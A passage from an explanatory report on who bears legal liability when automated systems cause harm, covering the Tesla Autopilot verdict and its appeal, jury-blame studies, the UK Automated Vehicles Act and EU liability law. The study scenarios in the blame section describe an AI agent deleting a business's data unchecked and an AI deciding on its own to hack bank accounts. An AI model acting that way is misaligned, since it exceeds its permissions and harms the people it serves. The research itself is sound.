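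Smith called Tesla's handling of the data "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it, a modest penalty. If the Highway Patrol had thrown the computers away, or the technician's work had overwritten the snapshot, the jury would not have seen it.

The episode tested in practice whether an outsider can reconstruct a machine's decision without relying on the word of those involved. A detailed record existed, but for five years only Tesla could read it, and Tesla might have to pay damages because of what it contained. The company has since tightened access to its cars' data, and greentheonly says he could not repeat the recovery after a similar crash today. Some newer laws give claimants a right to demand such evidence, which would make them less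 dependent on hackers.

The dispute may also have affected the size of the award. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it probably had a significant effect on the verdict. In its motion, Tesla calls the evidence about its handling of the data a "sideshow" and says that Bloom had ruled it irrelevant to punitive damages. Jurors did not have to explain the $200 million figure, so nobody can tell whether part of it was punishment for losing the record, which has little to do with Autopilot's design.

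### The appeal

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She held that Tesla had offered nothing new and that the evidence "more than supported" the jury's decision (Jalopnik, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*). Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups support Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that Tesla is being punished for adding one safety feature without adding three more, and that it could have reduced its risk of lawsuits by selling a car with no driver assistance. If other manufacturers draw that conclusion, drivers will lose features that prevent crashes.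 The worry is reasonable, but a company has less drastic ways to protect itself, such as preventing the software from running on roads that its own manual rules out.

The plaintiffs argued in their September answer that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). An appeals court asks whether a reasonable jury could have reached this verdict on the evidence, not whom the court itself would have blamed. That standard favours the plaintiffs on the 33% share of fault.

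The punitive damages are more vulnerable. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash, because the system met industry standards and Tesla had warned drivers against misusing it. Federal courts applying Florida law normally follow such rulings unless they have reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree. The plaintiffs need to show that their evidence was stronger than Banner's.

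Even if some punishment is allowed, the amount may be too high. Florida usually limits punitive damages to three times the compensation awarded to each claimant. Bloom applied that limit to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million, while Tesla applies it to its own share, which allows up to $127.71 million. The Chamber of Commerce's brief gives the example of a defendant who is 1% responsible for a $1 million loss. Under Bloom's reading, that defendant would pay $10,000 in compensation and up to $3 million in punishment, which is a good reason to prefer Tesla's reading. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award to three times compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla argues that the US Constitution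 limits the punishment further, to the amount it owes in compensation.

| What the appeals court might do | What Tesla would owe, before interest |
|---|---|
| Uphold everything | $242.57 million |
| Limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share | $170.28 million |
| Limit punitive damages to the same amount as Tesla's share | $85.14 million |
| Remove punitive damages | $42.57 million |
| Find that Tesla was not liable | Nothing |

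Tesla also wants the court to cut the compensation itself, partly because the jury gave Angulo $70 million when his lawyers had asked for $54 million. Curley (2026) reported that Tesla again urged the court in November to throw out the verdict. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. Tesla has settled at least four other Autopilot lawsuits, so no jury will divide the fault in those.

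### Where people put the blame

The jurors in Miami could divide fault only among people and companies, because the law does not treat Autopilot as someone who can be at fault. Any juror who thought the software itself was to blame had to assign that blame to a person or company. Two studies published in 2026 examined where such blame might go.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. Each read two of four short scenarios. In one, an AI agent deletes a business's important data without checking with anyone. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

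In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. Three of them started by assigning 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then reassigned the AI's share in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% |

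The first juror moved all of the AI's fault to the company that deployed it. The second divided it among the others in proportion to the shares they already had. The third lowered the company's share and raised the victim's and the user's by a combined amount greater than the AI's whole share. If the victim had lost $100,000, she would recover $90,000 with comparative fault under the first division and $75,000 under the third.

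Nguyen and colleagues call this movement "blame leakage" and measure it against two standards. If the company should take all the blame for what the AI did, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 cases, or 73%. If a proportional split is fair, it leaked in 26 of 95, or 27%. Choosing between the standards is a moral and legal question. The case for the stricter one is that an employer normally answers for all of an employee's fault, and a company should not be better off for replacing the employee with software. The lower figure is more informative about the jurors, because it leaves out those who merely scaled up their earlier answers.

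In a third round, each participant learned one of several sets of American rules for converting percentages of fault into payments, and a calculator showed the payments as they typed. Participants seldom changed a finding enough to alter who could collect. Those who did gave reasons unrelated to the rule or the money, so a juror's explanation may not reveal what influenced them.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story in which a person asks an AI to make money and the AI decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could rate one high without rating another low. In a version with only the user and the AI, 56 people gave the AI an average of 79.5 for causing the loss and the user 50.9. When the user had ordered the hacking, the averages were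 82 for the user and 62 for the AI.

Another experiment, with 160 recruits, added the company that developed the AI. In one version the company had skipped security tests, and in the other it had run them, learned that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway. Ratings of the user were lower than in the earlier experiment, significantly so where the AI itself had chosen to hack, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. The new story also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised, which should have made the user look worse. Participants in the two experiments were recruited at different times, so differences between the groups may explain some of the fall.

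If real jurors think the same way, the parties they hear about will strongly affect how they assign fault, and a user will look worse when nobody mentions the developer. The operator in Tempe was prosecuted without Uber as a co-defendant. In Miami, Tesla was on trial without McGee, but the jury still assigned him two-thirds of the fault.

Neither experiment can show whether the Miami jury blamed Autopilot, or to whom it assigned that blame. The participants worked alone online from a few paragraphs of agreed facts, while the jurors heard three weeks of disputed evidence and had to reach a verdict together. Fault shares from a story about deleted files also may not apply to a car crash, since jurors have driven cars and know what a stop sign requires. Still, the studies give lawyers and judges a reason to watch for the error of assigning a product's fault to its user or someone nearby.

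Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Victims could then collect all they are owed from any careless party able to pay, so misplaced blame would matter less, unless it fell on the victims themselves. In the Key Largo crash, such a rule would have made Tesla liable for all $129 million, even though it was found only one-third at fault. That is harsh on Tesla, but under the present rule Angulo and the Benavides family bear the loss if McGee cannot pay.

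## Laws that name the responsible party in advance

The Miami jury divided the fault for the Key Largo crash more than six years afterward, and an appeals court may still change the result. Legislatures can decide in advance who is responsible for a machine. Britain has done so for self-driving cars by requiring each car to have one responsible company. The European Union's broader rules for products and AI systems spread duties among several companies and help injured people prove their claims.

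### One company for each self-driving car

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* created a system for authorising self-driving cars. To qualify, a car must be able to travel safely and legally in particular places and conditions without needing someone to watch the road and be ready to step in immediately. Tesla's Autopilot and Uber's prototype would have failed this test because each depended on an attentive person behind the wheel.

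Every authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. A public register will record its name. The company may be the manufacturer, the developer or a partnership of the two, as Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* explains. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances, which should stop a manufacturer from handing the role to a shell company.

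One kind of self-driving feature needs a *user-in-charge*, a person who sits at the controls without driving and may have to take over. The other does not need anyone in the car who can drive, but a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey.

Naming one company in law does not free everyone else from responsibility. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager’s Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* describes an automated lorry that returns to its depot with a sensor covered in road dirt and is due out again at 5 am. If nobody checks the sensor and the lorry fails to detect another vehicle, investigators will ask why it left the depot as well as whether the software malfunctioned.

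The UK Parliament gave the user-in-charge immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives, but otherwise treated them as the driver. A drunk or unlicensed user-in-charge therefore breaks the law even if the car drives perfectly. So does one who sets off in a car that is obviously in a dangerous state. Someone who climbs into the back seat to sleep loses the immunity and commits a separate offence, which carries a life sentence if the car kills someone.

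### A crash before, during and after the request

Suppose Priya Nair is reading a novel at the controls of an authorised car on a motorway. The car can drive itself only in dry weather and rain is approaching, so at 6 pm it asks her to take over. The Act calls this a *transition demand*. It sets no fixed time for her to respond, but she must have long enough to prepare and take control. Suppose she has ten seconds, as in United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping, and a broken-down van is in the lane ahead.

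If the car hits the van at 5.59 pm, before the demand, Priya has not committed careless or dangerous driving, even though she never looked up. The government can fine the self-driving entity, suspend the authorisation, or order the entity to correct the fault and compensate road users. The injured van driver would claim from the car's insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* describes as the foundation for the newer law. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the crash.

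If the collision comes four seconds after the demand, Priya still has immunity, because the car must keep driving safely throughout the transition period. If she takes the wheel after six seconds, with the van only 30 metres away, she is the driver again. The law still protects her if the crash results from what the car had already done and she then drove as well as a careful and competent driver could. In Key Largo, Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact. If an authorised car did that, the late handover alone would not make the person at the wheel guilty.

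Priya's legal position changes once the ten seconds are up. The car must then alert her again and deal safely with the possibility that she does nothing. If it slows to a stop as designed, blocking a lane, and a motorcyclist hits it, prosecutors could treat her as a driver who ignored the request. But if the car carries on into the van at full speed, it has breached its safety requirements and she keeps her immunity for that collision.

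To rely on the immunity, Priya has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. If she argues that the car failed to stop safely, she needs only enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Much of this evidence will be in the car's data. The plaintiffs in Miami obtained Tesla's data only after five years and with a hacker's help. The British government can require companies by regulation to share data with insurers and public authorities, but it has not yet written the regulations.

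Under this design, nobody has to watch a machine that rarely fails, the task that proved too hard for Vasquez in Tempe. Some risk of a moral crumple zone remains at the end of the transition period, because ten seconds may be enough for someone reading a novel but too short for someone who has fallen asleep.

### A crime to hide the danger

A self-driving entity or licensed operator commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or withholds required safety information. An individual convicted of this can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Proving that they took all reasonable precautions gives the accused a defence to the basic offence.

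Regulations may require each company to nominate a person who is responsible for this information and agrees to the role. If the company commits the offence, the nominee is guilty too, unless they prove that they took all reasonable care to prevent it. A senior manager who consented to the offence is also guilty. After the Tempe crash, no court examined the people at Uber who had removed its safeguards. Under the British rules, the nominee would know beforehand that they could be prosecuted for what the company told the regulator.

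However, these offences punish concealment, not poor engineering. Suppose a company openly reports that its car waits a second before braking hard, as Uber's did, and the government authorises it anyway. If someone dies because of the delay, the company may lose its authorisation and pay a penalty, but nobody has committed an information offence.

No one can rely on the immunity yet. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, which sets out how safe a self-driving car must be. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, published by the trade association techUK in October 2026, reported that the transport department still had to analyse responses to its draft. techUK expects the remaining consultation, on the wider rules, around the turn of the year. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous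 Vehicles* (2026) anticipates broader use of approved cars from 2027.

Limits on advertising start sooner, on 7 January 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026). From then, it will be an offence to promote a car with words such as "self-driving", "driverless" or "drive itself" unless the government has authorised the car as automated. The maximum sentence is two years. The Tesla commercial that the Miami jury heard about said the car was "driving itself", a claim that would probably break the rule in a British advertisement.

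### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that first go on sale or into service from that date. Some governments are late. Ireland had not published a draft law by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government said it would meet the deadline. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so courts will apply both sets for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

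The directive makes a manufacturer liable for the harm that its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or over the internet. The provider of an AI system is a manufacturer, and so is a company that sells someone else's system under its own name. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

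The recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide courts) of the *Directive on liability for defective products* address several arguments that manufacturers might raise. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe. Foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration, such as a driver reaching for a phone. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias's point that nobody can predict a learning machine therefore does not in itself excuse the manufacturer from liability.

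Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of private data. Financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not qualify by themselves. A family in Herzberg's position could use these rules, but OQ, Derek Mobley and Hugging Face could not. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same limit to AI agents that handle money. JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their own agents cause, and the directive does not change that.

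### A claim against a dosing app

Clara Neumann, who has diabetes, uses an app that reads her glucose sensor and recommends insulin doses. The maker put the app on sale in September 2028 and updated its AI model in February 2029. One evening in March 2029, the app recommends 11 units. She injects them, her blood sugar drops dangerously low, and she collapses and breaks her wrist. Her treatment and lost earnings cost €40,000. The maker suggests that she skipped dinner.

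Clara has to prove the harm, the defect and the causal link between them. She can prove the harm with hospital records, but the evidence about the app is on the maker's computers. The directive lets her ask for it once she has shown her claim is plausible. A screenshot of the recommendation and the hospital's blood test should be enough for that. The court may order disclosure only of what is necessary and proportionate, so she would probably get that evening's log and the tests of the February update, but not all of the source code. The court can restrict who sees trade secrets and require the maker to present the log in a form she can understand.

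In five situations, the court must presume part of what Clara would otherwise have to prove.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as the court required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
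| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

If the maker ignores the court's order, Clara benefits from the first presumption. If the app could not keep the logs the law required, she benefits from the second. A recommendation of 900 units would be an obvious malfunction, but 11 units might have been right for a large meal.

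The claim is harder if the maker hands over everything. Suppose the log lists dozens of inputs and no expert can tell why the model chose 11 units. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty, and Clara could show that difficulty without explaining the model. She would still need evidence that a defect is likely. For example, the maker's records might include 14 complaints of low blood sugar in the three weeks after the update and two in the three weeks before. If the court then presumes a defect, it can also presume the causal link, because too much insulin typically causes low blood sugar.

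The maker can rebut each presumption. It might prove that the number of users had grown sevenfold in those weeks, or that 11 units was the correct dose for the meal she had entered. But it cannot defend itself by arguing that the app was safe when she first installed it, because it controlled the update. It would also be liable if it had not sent an update needed to keep the app safe.

The maker still escapes liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the maker controlled the product. Member states may remove this defence for some products.

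Clara's own conduct can reduce her compensation. If she had carelessly entered 90 grams of carbohydrate instead of 30, the court might cut the €40,000 by a quarter, to €30,000. A liable maker would owe her just as much if a hacker had exploited a weakness in the app to change the dose. If the app maker had built another company's faulty sensor into its product, she could collect the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost between themselves. No contract, including the app's terms of use, can take these rights away from her.

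### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The second presumption ties compensation to safety law, and for many AI systems that law will be the EU's AI Act. The Act divides the duties for *high-risk* systems between the provider and the deployer. These systems include credit-scoring tools, recruitment tools and AI in medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the provider's current requirements. Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* and Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) cover the deployer's main duties.

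| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs under its control |
| Instructions | Explain the purpose, accuracy and known risks | Use the system as instructed |
| Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Assign people with competence, training, authority and support |
| Risk | Test the system before release and reduce its risks | Monitor the system, and report risks and suspend use if they arise |

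If a bank bought a credit-scoring system, for instance, the provider would have to tell it how accurate the scores were and for whom they worked less well. The bank would have to have the scores checked by people who could refuse to follow them. These duties cover much of what the evidence on human review supports. The provider would also have to enable reviewers to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness is unlikely to be enough on its own, since the doctors in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice even after 20 hours of training about AI.

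Under Article 25 of the Act, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, a deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system becomes its provider. The same happens if a deployer substantially modifies the system or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. The refund agent in Helen Marsh's shop is not on the high-risk list. If she used it to rank applicants for a customer service job, the shop would take on a provider's duties, including documenting and testing a system it had not built.

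These high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. A system in use before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting the Act's logging duty.

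The delay also weakens the Product Liability Directive at first. If Clara's app had gone on sale in 2027, she could not have relied on the AI Act's logging rule to presume a defect. She would have needed another safety law that required logs, or one of the other presumptions.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but gives injured people no right to compensation. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a third law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover part of this gap. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including those against deployers. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025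 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

That leaves a gap for people harmed when a deployer misuses a sound product. Suppose a hospital ignores the instructions for a system that ranks emergency patients, and a patient dies waiting. Because the system was not defective, the family cannot rely on the Product Liability Directive. They have to prove the hospital's fault under national law, without the presumptions that would help Clara. Victims of discrimination by a recruitment tool also have to use other laws, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, which may help if the software made the decision alone.

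### Comparing the two designs

The British design is easier for an outsider to use. Anyone can look up which company is responsible for a car, and the injured van driver does not need to know whether a camera or a line of code failed. This is possible because the government authorises a particular feature for particular roads. It could not easily do the same for a general AI agent, which might answer complaints and write software on the same day. Authorisation requires describing an activity in advance, and few people could have done that for what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

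The EU's rules do not need such a list, since they apply to any defective product. The drawback is that claimants must still go to court and argue about what went wrong. But they can sue several companies, including the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU.

Under the directive, Tesla would owe the full $129 million that the Miami jury set as compensation, as it would under joint and several liability. It would owe no punitive damages, because the directive provides only for compensation, so it would owe a total of about half the $243 million verdict. The plaintiffs would still have had to prove that Autopilot was defective, but a jury could not have excused the design just because drivers sometimes look away.

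Britain may adopt parts of both. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI as products under the strict liability rules. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the consultation ends on 14 January 2027 and the final report is expected in late 2027.

### Objections to both laws

Under the British scheme, insurers will pay victims first, so they want data showing whether a person or the car was in control. They also worry about cyberattacks, which could cause many crashes at once. The Act allows rules on data sharing, but this is only a partial solution until the rules exist. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne report the law firm Stewarts' objection that the draft safety principles do not expressly cover data collection, monitoring or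 cybersecurity. The firm also considers a promise to "be considerate around" vulnerable road users weaker than the standard of a careful and competent driver.

techUK supports keeping the principles short and based on driving behaviour, and wants the government to publish a guide to where other rules deal with concerns such as cybersecurity. That would work if those other rules are strict. A short statement of how a car should drive is easier to test, but it cannot establish what happened in a crash if no other rule requires the car to keep the evidence.

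Makers have reason to dislike the EU's presumptions, which Chambers' *Defective by design* describes as tilting the scales towards claimants. A company might lose a case over a safe product because it cannot prove why a complex model behaved as it did. But the claimant must first show that a defect or causal link was likely, and the company can keep better records than any customer. Small software firms can get some protection by agreeing with a larger manufacturer that it will not recover compensation from them, but they cannot use that agreement against the injured person.

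For claimants, the directive's requirements are still too demanding. Clara needs a lawyer, an expert and enough evidence to persuade a court before she sees the log. Consumer groups wanted companies to have to prove that their products were safe. EU lawmakers refused to reverse the burden of proof entirely, reasoning that companies already face liability without fault. How much the compromise helps will depend on when judges consider proof "excessively" difficult, which may vary by country.

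*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the July amendments mostly bought time. Raposo is right that the central duties on logging, instructions and oversight survived unchanged. But the amendments also let smaller companies use simpler documentation, and AI in machinery is no longer directly subject to the high-risk rules, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

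Some legal scholars prefer to tie liability to fault. They argue that a company that took every reasonable precaution has done nothing wrong, and that making it pay anyway may discourage useful products and blur the difference between careful and careless makers. The economist Steven Shavell gave the best-known reply in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose a carefully designed robot still injures ten people a year, and each injury costs €50,000. Under a fault rule, the victims bear the €500,000, and the company has no financial reason to sell fewer robots. Under strict liability, the company bears it and raises its prices. If customers won't pay the higher price, the robots' benefits probably didn't justify the injuries.

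Shavell's argument is weaker when a product benefits people who do not pay for it, as with a car that also protects pedestrians. Holding the manufacturer liable for every remaining injury could keep a safer car off the road. The EU's defence for undiscoverable defects reduces that risk a little, but it leaves people injured by the least predictable failures to bear their own losses.
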